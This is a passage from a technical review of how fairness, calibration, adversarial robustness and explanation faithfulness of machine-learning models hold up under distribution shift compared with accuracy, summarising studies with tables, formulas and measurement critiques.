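| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
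| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| New method, one linear model | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| New method, several sets of rules | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

The standard methods lost between 12% and 23% of their fidelity, and versions of the new method lost between 0% and about 7%. The single linear model had little fidelity to lose, since it agreed with the network in only 57% of cases on the school data. But the version with several sets of rules started with at least as much fidelity as the standard methods and still lost less. The researchers measured source fidelity on the same data they used to build the explanations, so some of the loss might also have appeared on new people from the same place.

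The new method applies adversarial training to the explanation. If B is the complex model and E the explanation, it looks for

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\text{loss}\big(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here the loss measures how much E and B disagree, and δ is a small change to the data of a person x, mostly to a few characteristics. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at least as large as the loss under the worst shift that changes everyone's data by the same δ. Making the resulting loss small therefore protects the explanation against all such shifts.

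They also varied the shift in artificial data with 2 to 10 variables. When the correlations between variables changed, explanations from the new method lost less than 10% of their fidelity. MUSE lost the most, closely followed by LIME and SHAP. When only the averages or variances changed, LIME and SHAP did almost as well as the new method, but MUSE was again fragile. The losses under changed correlations fit the hospital example, in which the imitation relied on a variable that was only correlated with the one the network used.

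The artificial data had random labels, so the network's accuracy on it is not meaningful. The main results on real data do not include the network's accuracy. Neither experiment can therefore show whether fidelity falls faster than accuracy.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured fidelity and accuracy under one shift, though only with a small network and one dataset. Eshbaugh trained the network to predict Californian house prices on data from areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and trained a linear model to imitate it. Fidelity was measured by R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the linear model reproduced.

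In the poorest 10% of areas, the network's typical error rose by only 6%, from 0.519 to 0.548, but fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. In the richest 10%, the error rose by 79%, to 0.927, while fidelity stayed at about 0.65. Fidelity therefore failed before accuracy only in the poorest areas. In the richest areas, the linear model predicted prices better than the network it imitated, so high fidelity did not show that the network was accurate.

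Part of the fall in fidelity in poorer areas may come from the use of R², which measures the disagreement between the two models relative to the variance of the network's predictions. An average squared disagreement of 0.1 gives an R² of 0.67 if that variance is 0.3, but only 0.29 if it is 0.14. If predicted prices vary less in poorer areas, R² can fall even when the imitation is as close as before.

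### Do word rankings stay faithful on new kinds of text?

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected word rankings to become less faithful on new kinds of text, but *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) often found higher faithfulness scores there. They trained BERT, an earlier language model, to classify the sentiment of reviews. Three datasets had positive and negative labels and contained sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and reviews of restaurants and other businesses (Yelp). Another three also had a neutral label and contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each model on its own dataset and on the other two in its group, which gave 12 shifts.

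For each test they compared five ranking methods with a random ranking of the words. They averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness over explanations that contained the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. They also reported the model's F1, a measure of classification performance that reflects both missed and false detections, so this study does allow a comparison between faithfulness and performance on the primary task.

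For the model trained on Yelp, DeepLift, one of the five methods, had higher comprehensiveness scores on new data, but its advantage over random rankings did not grow. It scored 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, while random rankings scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, a difference of 0.04 each time. The raw scores can mislead because deleting words had more effect on the new texts, even when the words were chosen at random.

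Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging a ranking by how much better it scores than a random one. Scaled attention, which combines the weight the model gives each word with how sensitive its answer is to that weight, was the best method by this standard. The table gives the sufficiency of scaled attention for models trained on Yelp and IMDB.

| Training → test data | F1 | Scaled attention | Random ranking | Advantage |
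|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Yelp | 96.9 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| IMDB → IMDB | 91.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| IMDB → SST | 85.8 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

On SST, the Yelp model's sufficiency rose by 0.13 while its advantage over a random ranking more than halved. On IMDB, its advantage grew although F1 fell by more than eight points. Faithfulness failed before accuracy most clearly when the IMDB model was tested on Yelp, where F1 stayed almost the same but the advantage fell from 0.23 to 0.13.

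F1 fell in all 12 shifts, by between 0.1 and 10.7 points. Scaled attention's advantage in sufficiency rose in six shifts, fell in five and did not change in one, and the counts were the same for comprehensiveness. This is strong evidence against a general rule that rankings lose faithfulness before models lose accuracy, at least for this model and task. Scaled attention also had the best scores in every test, so a developer who chose it on source data would have had the best method for the new data too.

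Weaker methods were less dependable. For the model trained on instrument reviews, three of the other four methods beat a random ranking in comprehensiveness on the source data, but only one did on pantry reviews.

### Models that predict from an extract

Some models select an extract from a text and classify the text using only that extract. The extract is a faithful explanation in a limited sense, because the classifier receives no other words. It does not show why the model selected it. The concern is whether these models still classify well on new data.

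Chrysostomou and Aletras also used the 12 shifts to test two designs that classify a text from an extract. HardKuma learns to select the extract and classify it together. Its F1 was not significantly different from that of a similar full-text model in nine cases. For example, after training on digital music, it scored 53.3 on musical instruments, compared with 54.2 for the full-text model. FRESH chooses the extract with a separate ranking method. With its two best ranking methods, it matched the full-text model in five cases.

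These results are surprisingly good for models that discard most of the text, but a comparison over five training runs can miss real differences. Two models can also score similarly because both fail. After training on film reviews, HardKuma scored 47.2 on Yelp and its full-text counterpart scored 41.0. Random guessing between two equally common answers would score about 50.

FRESH with scaled attention lost far more performance than the full-text model when both were trained on Yelp and tested on SST sentences. Its score fell from 94.0 on Yelp to 59.3 on SST, while the full-text model's fell from 96.9 to 86.8. HardKuma trained on Yelp scored higher than FRESH on SST, at 72.4, but it still selected few words, as it had learned to do on Yelp. It selected 14% of the words in these short sentences, compared with 57% for the version trained on SST.

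### Dictionaries and the directions a model uses

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) connects changes in a model's activations to errors in its dictionary. Let h be the activations at one layer and M = 𝔼[hhᵀ] their second moment, a table of the average product of every pair of activations. The eigenvalues of M, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, give the average squared size of the activations along each of M's main directions.

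The explanation concentrates on the r largest directions. Let Π<sub>S</sub> and Π<sub>T</sub> be the projections onto these directions on source and target data, and let Π<sub>D</sub> be the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. Lim and colleagues define the "faithfulness gap" as

$$G=\lVert \Pi_T-\Pi_D\rVert_F,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the dictionary matches the source data perfectly, so that Π<sub>D</sub> = Π<sub>S</sub>, then

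$$G \le \frac{2}{\gamma_S}\,\lVert M_T-M_S\rVert_F, \qquad \frac{\gamma_T}{2}\,G^2 \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,G^2.$$

γ is the gap between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues on the source or target data, and λ₁ and λ<sub>d</sub> are the largest and smallest eigenvalues on the target data. The excess loss is the average squared size of what the dictionary's main directions miss, minus the same average for the best r directions.

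For example, suppose there are two activations and r is 1. On source data, the average squared size is 9 along the main direction and 1 at right angles to it. A shift then turns the main direction by 30 degrees. The best single direction now misses 1, but the old one misses 9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 3, so the excess loss is 2. The gap is 0.71, while the bound allows up to 1.41. The bound can be much too high. If the shift doubled M without turning any direction, for instance, the gap would be zero.

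Lim and colleagues tested dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, language models much smaller than current ones. The target data were web text from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models invent facts. They measured comprehensiveness as the drop in the score of the model's answer after deleting the 32 most important features, divided by the drop after deleting all features. This ratio can exceed 1 because some of the remaining features may lower the answer's score. The table gives results for dictionaries built on source data and left unchanged. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31.

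| Dictionary and measure | Source data | Later web text | Financial filings | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder, gap | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| GPT-2 transcoder, comprehensiveness | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia transcoder, gap | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| Pythia transcoder, comprehensiveness | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia sparse autoencoder, gap | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |
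| Pythia sparse autoencoder, comprehensiveness | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |

The gap grew in every case, and it mostly grew more for financial filings and adversarial prompts than for later web text. But comprehensiveness fell clearly in only one of nine cases, GPT-2 on adversarial prompts, and often rose. These figures do not support Lim and colleagues' conclusion that dictionary explanations generally do not remain faithful under shift, but they do not prove that the dictionaries stayed faithful either. Comprehensiveness may have risen for the same reason as in the review data, and the study has no comparison with randomly chosen features.

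The sparse autoencoder also had a gap of 9.95 on source data, close to the maximum, so the assumption that a dictionary starts out aligned with the model's main directions was far from true for it.

Lim and colleagues propose a quick repair that uses about 2,000 unlabelled target activations to rotate the dictionary towards the new main directions and then refits the decoder. For the GPT-2 transcoder on adversarial prompts, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.963. Rotation alone reduced the gap to zero but lowered comprehensiveness to 0.44, so a small gap does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The full repair also raised comprehensiveness on source data, from 1.011 to 1.109, so some of its benefit is unrelated to the shift.

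The study does not compare how well the language models predict source and target text, so it cannot show whether their dictionaries fail before their predictions do.

### Can features recognise a concept in unfamiliar text?

Other researchers test whether dictionary features still detect a concept when the text changes. They usually compare the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using Gemma-2-9B and eight shifted datasets. Some datasets had translated text, and others had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built on dictionary features often did worse than linear probes.

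Some of the features were irrelevant to the concept. The eight features selected for a classifier meant to detect the phrase "living room" included one for living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for the task of detecting whether a text answers a question.

Linear probes are not always reliable on new data either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked inside Gemma 2 for signals of whether a question was answerable. The best sparse autoencoder features were about 80% accurate on passages like those used to find them, and the probes were about 90% accurate. Both did well on simple equations, but on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, the probes did badly while a few features did well. Suitable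 features also existed for some of the other datasets, but a search on the original passages did not find them.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied new combinations of familiar concepts. In their simplest example, the training data pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but the test data pair 1 with 3. When a model stores more concepts than it has activations, a linear probe that is perfect on the familiar combinations can fail on the new one. Sparse autoencoders also failed on new combinations.

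To find out why, the researchers replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best features for each input. This search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary, but it did not close the gap when it used the autoencoder's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were wrong. This suggests that part of the problem exists before any shift and only becomes visible on new data. It would also explain why the repair by Lim and colleagues helped on source data.

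*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features gave better accuracy than image models' original representations on images from outside the training distribution.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that dictionary features learned by sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers than a linear probe. A member of the team replied that a large gap in performance still suggested the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

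The objection matters for faithfulness because a human label such as "harmful" may not match the concept that the model uses. A feature that detects harmful prompts poorly could then still be good at predicting which prompts the model will refuse. These experiments also cannot show whether features and probes fail before the underlying model does, because they measure how well the features and probes classify text without comparing this with the model's performance on its own task under the same shift.

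## Is there one pattern across the four properties?

No single pattern fits all four properties. Attack resistance usually falls further than accuracy, but a model's resistance on source data is a good predictor of its resistance on the changed data. Fairness can change a lot or hardly at all, and fairness on source data is often a poor guide to fairness elsewhere. Calibration error often rises by fewer points than accuracy falls. Results for explanations are mixed. Some of the apparent fragility comes from how researchers select and measure models.

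### How predictable is accuracy?

Fairness, calibration, robustness and explanations can be called unpredictable only in comparison with accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on the original test data with its accuracy on new data. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.997 for CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 0.984 for models tested on satellite images taken several years after the training images. Training a model for longer, giving it more images or changing its size moved it along the same line.

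They offer a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose there are two categories, and the inputs in each form a round cloud. A linear classifier is more accurate if the centres of the clouds are far apart, relative to the clouds' width, in the direction it uses. Now let a shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the width by γ, and also push the centres in a random direction. If each input consists of many numbers, the random direction is almost certainly close to a right angle to the one the classifier uses. The push then hardly matters, and

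$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}}) \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}),$$

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with a source accuracy of 90% has a target accuracy of 81.5%, and one with 97.7% has 91.9%.

The linear relation no longer holds if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. This fits an exception that Miller and colleagues found. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with a source accuracy of 95% had target accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Errors in the training labels can reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models with higher source accuracy had lower target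 accuracy when enough labels were wrong. On satellite images, stopping the training before the models had memorised the wrong labels prevented the reversal.

Averaging over images also helps produce the line relating source and target accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched target datasets for images on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital absent from training, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 selected by the search, about three-quarters of the total. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. The researchers confirmed the reversal on models not used in the search, though they tested them on the same selected images.

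Overall accuracy has an advantage over a fairness gap because it averages over everyone, while the gap compares parts of the data. The gap can also hide opposite patterns for different conditions. In the Australian skin images, the model that Schrouff and colleagues tested recognised moles less accurately in older patients, with a gap of 39 points between age groups. It recognised seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, more accurately in older patients, with a gap of 32 points. The overall age gap of about 21 points combined these and other conditions.

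*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* takes the criticism further, arguing that most popular target datasets show the line because they contain no shift that lowers the accuracy of models relying on incidental cues. If so, accuracy may be less predictable in use than in these tests.

### Several properties in the same experiment

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) made the broadest direct comparison in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine kinds of image classifier already trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 versions on new tasks, and tested them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. For each version, they measured accuracy, ECE, accuracy under attack and a form of demographic parity.

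Target accuracy followed a rising line when plotted against source accuracy on only some pairs. On others, models with almost the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, all models failed on the target data, or there was no clear relation. Wenzel and colleagues never found a falling line. This is compatible with the reversals that Salaudeen and colleagues found, because those appeared only in selected parts of the target data.

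Wenzel and colleagues then calculated how well each score on source data predicted the same score on target data. On average, all did so moderately well, with accuracy under attack the most predictable and calibration the least. Testing a model on artificially distorted source images predicted its calibration on target data noticeably better than testing it on the original images, but helped little with the other measures. For every measure, the best predictions came from testing the model on a different target dataset.

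They also used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many related scores. Accuracy and accuracy under attack largely shared one factor, while calibration and demographic parity each had their own. A model's accuracy therefore did little to predict its calibration or parity.

The study design limits these results in two ways. The parity measure compared groups that an algorithm created by dividing up the images, rather than real groups such as women and men. The training methods also did not include adversarial training, so a model's resistance to attack may mostly have reflected its accuracy. But Li, Wang and colleagues found a similarly strong relation between source and target scores in models with adversarial training, which makes the result for attack resistance more convincing.

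The result for calibration seems to conflict with that of Minderer and colleagues, who found that the best-calibrated families of ImageNet models largely stayed the best on new images. The choice of data may explain the difference. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy was almost perfectly predictable on variants of ImageNet, but less so on their more varied datasets. The relation between calibration and target accuracy even reversed between wildlife photographs and satellite images. They conclude that several published findings about robustness, sometimes presented as general, hold for only some datasets.

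Calibration can also fail while accuracy stays predictable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) ranks models by how often they agree with one another on unlabelled images and compares this ranking with their true accuracy. On two target datasets, calibration error rose greatly, but the rank correlations were still 0.93 and 0.98, with the higher correlation on the dataset with the worse calibration.

### Does success on one new dataset predict success on another?

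Many studies test a model on a single target dataset. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) examined how well such a test predicts performance on other datasets. They fine-tuned three families of language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly measured accuracy on the source dataset and seven others.

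Accuracy on two target datasets may rise together simply because the model is improving at the task. To remove this effect, they calculated the model's effective robustness on each target dataset d at each point t in training, using a fitted curve f<sub>d</sub>, and then correlated the results:

$$e_{d,t} = \mathrm{acc}_{d,t} - f_d(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source},t}), \qquad \rho_{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}(e_{d_1},e_{d_2}).$$

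A positive ρ means that when the model does better than expected on one dataset, it also tends to do so on the other.

They found no consistent pattern. For one pair of target datasets, ρ was 0.56 for SmolLM 3B, 0.29 for OLMo2 32B and −0.99 for OLMo2 7B, although all three models had the same source dataset. Accuracy could also vary widely between target datasets. A version of OPT 30B had an accuracy of 96% on its source data, 86% on one target dataset and 50% on another, which is no better than guessing.

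The individual correlations are uncertain because successive measurements of one model during training are not independent, and accuracy was often close to chance. The study also covers only one task and measures only accuracy. Still, if even accuracy on one target dataset is weak evidence of accuracy on another, a fairness or calibration result from a single hospital calls for at least as much caution.

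### The results side by side

The table compares studies from all four areas. In the verdict columns, "property" means the secondary property decayed more than accuracy or was less predictable, and "accuracy" means the reverse. "Depends" means the verdict on excess decay changes with the baseline, and a dash means the study gives no such comparison. For share retained, the score is 100% minus the gap or ECE.

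| Property | Study and shift | Accuracy | Secondary property | Points lost | Share retained | Excess decay | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Schrouff and colleagues, skin images, US to Colombia | 88.5% → 76.9% | Age gap 1.1 → 12.9 points | About equal | About equal | Yes | – |
| Fairness | Schrouff and colleagues, general to cardiac intensive care | 78.6% → 79.7% | Sex gap about 1 → 2.7 points | Property | Property | Yes | – |
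| Fairness | Ding and colleagues, census, 2014 to 2018 | Slight fall | Parity gap almost unchanged | Accuracy | Accuracy | No | – |
| Fairness | Yang and colleagues, chest X-rays, Boston to elsewhere | – | – | – | – | – | Property |
| Calibration | *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles*, single network, distorted CIFAR-10 | 96.0% → 76.1% | ECE 2.3% → 15.3% | Accuracy | Accuracy | Depends | – |
| Calibration | Minderer and colleagues, best newer models, distorted ImageNet | Fell | ECE changed much less | Accuracy | Accuracy | Depends | – |
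| Calibration | Wenzel and colleagues, 172 dataset pairs | – | – | – | – | – | Property |
| Attack resistance | Li, Wang and colleagues, most robust CIFAR-10 model | 93.2% → 76.0% | Robust accuracy 70.7% → 44.4% | Property | Property | Depends | Accuracy |
| Attack resistance | Alhamoud and colleagues, new style of picture | 92.8% → 75.3% | Robust accuracy 76.0% → 56.7% | Property | Property | Depends | – |
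| Attack resistance | Alhamoud and colleagues, tissue from a new hospital | 95.3% → 91.4% | Robust accuracy 83.3% → 61.0% | Property | Property | Yes | – |
| Attack resistance | Wenzel and colleagues, 172 dataset pairs | – | – | – | – | – | Accuracy |
| Explanations | Eshbaugh, house prices, poorest areas | Error up 6% | Fidelity 0.65 → 0.29 | – | Property | Yes | – |
| Explanations | Eshbaugh, house prices, richest areas | Error up 79% | Fidelity almost unchanged | Accuracy | Accuracy | No | – |
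| Explanations | Chrysostomou and Aletras, reviews, 12 shifts | F1 fell in all 12 | Advantage over random rankings rose in 6, fell in 5 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | – |

Some of the largest losses in the table are in attack resistance, but a developer can usually estimate them in advance and identify which models will remain most resistant. Fairness sometimes changes by only a point or two, yet the model that is fairest on source data may be among the least fair on other data.

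Fairness can be unpredictable even if accuracy within each group is perfectly predictable. Suppose two groups each follow the line that Miller and colleagues describe, with a slope of 0.7 for older patients and 0.9 for younger ones. One model is 90% accurate for both groups on source data. On target data, its accuracy is 81.5% for older patients and 87.6% for younger ones, a gap of about 6 points. A second model is less fair on source data, with 92% for older patients and 88% for younger ones. Its target accuracies are 83.7% and 85.5%, a gap of less than 2 points, because it started with an advantage for older patients, whom the shift harms more. Even without noise, a set of such models could produce the negative correlations that Yang and colleagues found in chest X-rays.

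### How much of the pattern comes from measurement?

A gap that developers have tuned to zero can only grow, and chance differences between patients usually keep the measured gap above zero even when the true gap is zero. A rough calculation from the group sizes in the skin study suggests that, if accuracy did not depend on age, chance would produce an average gap of about 3 points between the four age groups in the US data and about 5 points in the smaller Colombian dataset. The measured US gap was 1.1 points, less than chance alone would produce on average. The measured Colombian gap was 12.9 points, most of which chance does not explain. In the much larger Australian dataset, chance would produce less than 2 points of the 21-point gap.

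Selecting the fairest of many models makes later disappointment likely even if the population stays the same. Suppose 50 models all have a true gap of 6 points, and each measurement has an independent random error of typically 2 points. The model that looks fairest will have a measured gap of about 1.5 points on average. On new patients from the same hospital, its gap will return to about 6. If the true gaps vary around an average μ with variance τ², and the measurement errors have variance σ², the true gap to expect from a model with a measured gap m is

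$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(m-\mu),$$

provided that both follow bell curves. When the two variances are equal, half of a model's apparent advantage is due to luck.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, chose among corrected models by their average accuracy across groups on a tuning set, which in most of the datasets had only two examples from each minority group. The chosen models were considerably more accurate on the tuning set than on the test data. Some overestimation was inevitable, because a model can classify two examples correctly by luck. A model that guesses between two answers has a 25% chance of getting both right, so among 20 such models at least one almost certainly will.

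The negative correlations in chest X-rays do not have this problem, because they use the whole set of models. But selection does affect another comparison by Yang and colleagues, between the models they selected on source data and whichever model had the smallest measured gap on target data. That smallest gap is also partly due to chance, so any other choice would tend to look worse, even if source fairness perfectly predicted true fairness elsewhere.

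When a metric starts near zero, comparing models by the ratio of its values after and before a shift can make the better model look worse. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the ECE of the six thinned copies rose to about 16 times its original value, while that of the single network rose to less than 7 times. Yet the copies were better calibrated both before and after the shift.

Researchers may also be more likely to run and publish tests where they expect a failure. Schrouff and colleagues present their two medical applications as cases where fairness does not transfer, which shows that such failures happen but not how often. Some contrary results have been published, including the stable parity gap in census data and the explanations that became more faithful on new reviews. This bias is hard to estimate because unpublished tests leave no record. Studies that cover many existing datasets, such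 as that of Wenzel and colleagues, are less prone to it than studies of one striking failure.

None of these artefacts explains the loss of attack resistance on tissue images from a new hospital, where robust accuracy started far from zero and fell much further than accuracy. The artefacts matter most for small fairness gaps and ratios of calibration error.

### A test that avoids these problems

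A better study would fix its shifts, groups and measures in advance and report every result. It would also test several strengths of each shift, because accuracy can hold up under a mild shift and fall sharply under a stronger one. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise. One type of network was 97%, 84% and 55% accurate at three successively higher levels of noise.

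The researchers would split the source data into three separate parts. They would choose models on the first part, measure their scores on the second, and repeat the measurement on the third. The difference between the last two measurements would show how much scores vary without a shift. Each group's sample should be the same size in the source and target data, so that chance does not widen the gap between groups more in one than in the other.

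The study would also include models with and without training for the property. If g is the gap, the benefit of fairness training is

$$B = g(\text{ordinary model}) - g(\text{model trained to be fair}),$$

and the researchers would calculate B on both source and target data. This avoids the floor at zero, because both models face the same shift. It can also change the verdict. In the experiment on faces by An and colleagues, B for fairness training was 2.4 points on source data but only 0.1 on new faces. For the age adjustment in intensive care, B was positive in the general units but about −11 points in the cardiac units.

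For attack resistance, B is the gain in robust accuracy from training, which was 60.9 points on tissue from the new hospital. The trained models' robust accuracy on source data was 83.3%, so the gain there was at most 83.3 points. At least 73% of the gain therefore carried over to the new hospital, although attack resistance still fell by many points. In the two fairness experiments, almost none of the gain from training carried over.

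Finally, a comparison of predictability has to allow for the greater noise in fairness gaps. If r is the correlation between two measurements of the same models on separate samples from one population, then

$$R_{\text{measured}} \approx R_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_{\text{source}}\; r_{\text{target}}}.$$

Suppose the true correlation between source and target scores is 0.9 for both accuracy and fairness. If r is 0.98 for accuracy and 0.5 for the fairness gap, the measured correlations will be about 0.88 and 0.45, and fairness will wrongly appear much less predictable. Researchers could correct for this by measuring r for both.

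## Why would a constraint fail on data where the task still succeeds?

A constraint can fail while the task still succeeds because the two depend on the data in different ways. Overall accuracy may barely change when accuracy in a small group falls sharply. A correction that developers fitted to the source data may not work on the target data. Fairness and accuracy also depend on different relationships in the data staying the same, and two equally accurate models can differ in almost everything else. Each of these mechanisms explains only some of the results so far, and only some of the mechanisms imply that constraints tend to fail first.

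### Averages hide small groups

Suppose a shift lowers accuracy by d points in a group that makes up a share p of the population, and affects nobody else. Overall accuracy falls by only p × d points, but if the group and everyone else started with the same accuracy, the gap between them grows to d points. For example, if a hospital's model is 90% accurate for everyone and a shift lowers its accuracy to 75% for a group that makes up 10% of patients, overall accuracy falls to 88.5%. The hospital might take this for ordinary variation, although the gap has grown to 15 points.

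Usually a shift affects everyone to some degree. If the small group loses d₁ points and everyone else loses d₂, then

$$\text{loss of accuracy} = p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_2, \qquad \text{growth of the gap} = d_1 - d_2.$$

The accuracy gap between a group and everyone else grows by more points than overall accuracy falls only if the group's loss, d₁, is more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times everyone else's loss, d₂, where p is the group's share of the population. This threshold is about 2.1 for a group that makes up 10% of the population and 3 for a group that makes up half. The group therefore doesn't have to be small, but it has to lose more than twice as much accuracy as everyone else.

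The difference arises because overall accuracy is an average over people, while most fairness measures compare groups regardless of their size. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that their measure of disparity does not depend on the groups' relative sizes.

The arithmetic is certain, but how often real shifts harm groups this unequally is an open question. In Australia and New Zealand, the skin model lost one point for patients under 30 and almost 22 for those over 65, which is far above the threshold. In Colombia, the loss for the oldest adults was 2.8 times the loss for the youngest.

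Group size explains little of the gap between women and men in the chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues studied. The false-positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and women made up 48% of the images from the Boston hospital. If their share among ill patients was similar, the overall rate rose by about 2.3 points, so the average did not hide much of the increase. This leaves open why the shift harmed women about five times as much as men. Group size also cannot explain losses of attack resistance or calibration that researchers measure over all inputs together.

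### Constraints fitted to source data

Developers usually enforce a constraint by using source data to choose a few numbers, such as a cut-off score for each group, a temperature or the weight of a penalty. These choices can fail because the source data were only a sample or because the population later changes.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, studied the problem of sampling. They asked whether a model that meets a fairness rule on its training examples will also meet it on new examples from the same distribution, and concluded that one should expect slight violations. Training under constraints is often a contest between two players,

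$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_0(x_i;\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j\,\ell_j(x_i;\theta)\Big].$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ₀ is its ordinary loss, and ℓ<sub>j</sub> measures the violation of constraint j, with a positive average if the model breaks the constraint. One player adjusts the model, and the other raises the penalty λ<sub>j</sub> while the violation continues.

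Training only requires the model to meet the rule on the training data, so the model tends to end up at the edge of what the rule allows. A small chance difference in a new sample can then make it break the rule. A complex model can also meet the rule by memorising individuals. For example, it could learn to flag a few particular patients from the group it flags too rarely, which would equalise the rates in the training data but not among new patients.

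Cotter and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the model on one half of the data and the penalties on the other. The model can't meet the constraint by memorising, because it never trains on the patients used to check the constraint. In the usual analysis, the possible difference between the measured and the true violation grows with the model's complexity. With two datasets, under certain assumptions, this difference depends mainly on the number of constraints m and the number of examples n, and is roughly proportional to √(m/n).

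They tested a simplified version of the method on four tasks: predicting which US communities have high crime rates, whether two descriptions refer to the same business, whether a person earns more than $50,000, and whether a defendant will reoffend. The table gives the error rate and the largest violation of any constraint, in percentage points. A negative violation means the model more than met every constraint.

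| Task | Error, one dataset, training → test | Violation, one dataset, training → test | Test error, two datasets | Violation, two datasets, penalty data → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 15.3% → 17.3% | 0 → 2.2 | 19.9% | 0 → −0.8 |
| Businesses | 21.6% → 22.2% | 2.6 → 7.3 | 22.1% | 4.0 → 7.2 |
| Income | 13.2% → 15.6% | 0 → 1.1 | 16.9% | 0 → 0.5 |
| Reoffending | 21.6% → 35.3% | −0.5 → 3.8 | 37.8% | −0.3 → 0.4 |

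With one dataset, violations increased in all four tasks. The error rate also increased, and the violation clearly increased by more only in the businesses task. That task had 19 constraints, so its largest violation was more likely to be high by chance. Constraints do overfit, but these results don't suggest that they generally overfit more than the task does. Using two datasets nearly eliminated the violations in three tasks but added 1.3 to 2.6 points of error.

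Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, calculate how much more sensitive a fairness gap can be to the sample than overall accuracy is. In a sample of 1,000, one person can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points. In the version of the demographic parity gap that Laakom and colleagues use, changing one person's data can alter the gap by up to

$$s = \frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2},$$

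where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and the 2s prevent division by zero if a group is empty. With groups of 100 and 900, s is 1.1 points. They then prove that the gap on new data exceeds the gap on the training data by an average of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\;\mathbb{E}[s^2]\;I(W;V)}.$$

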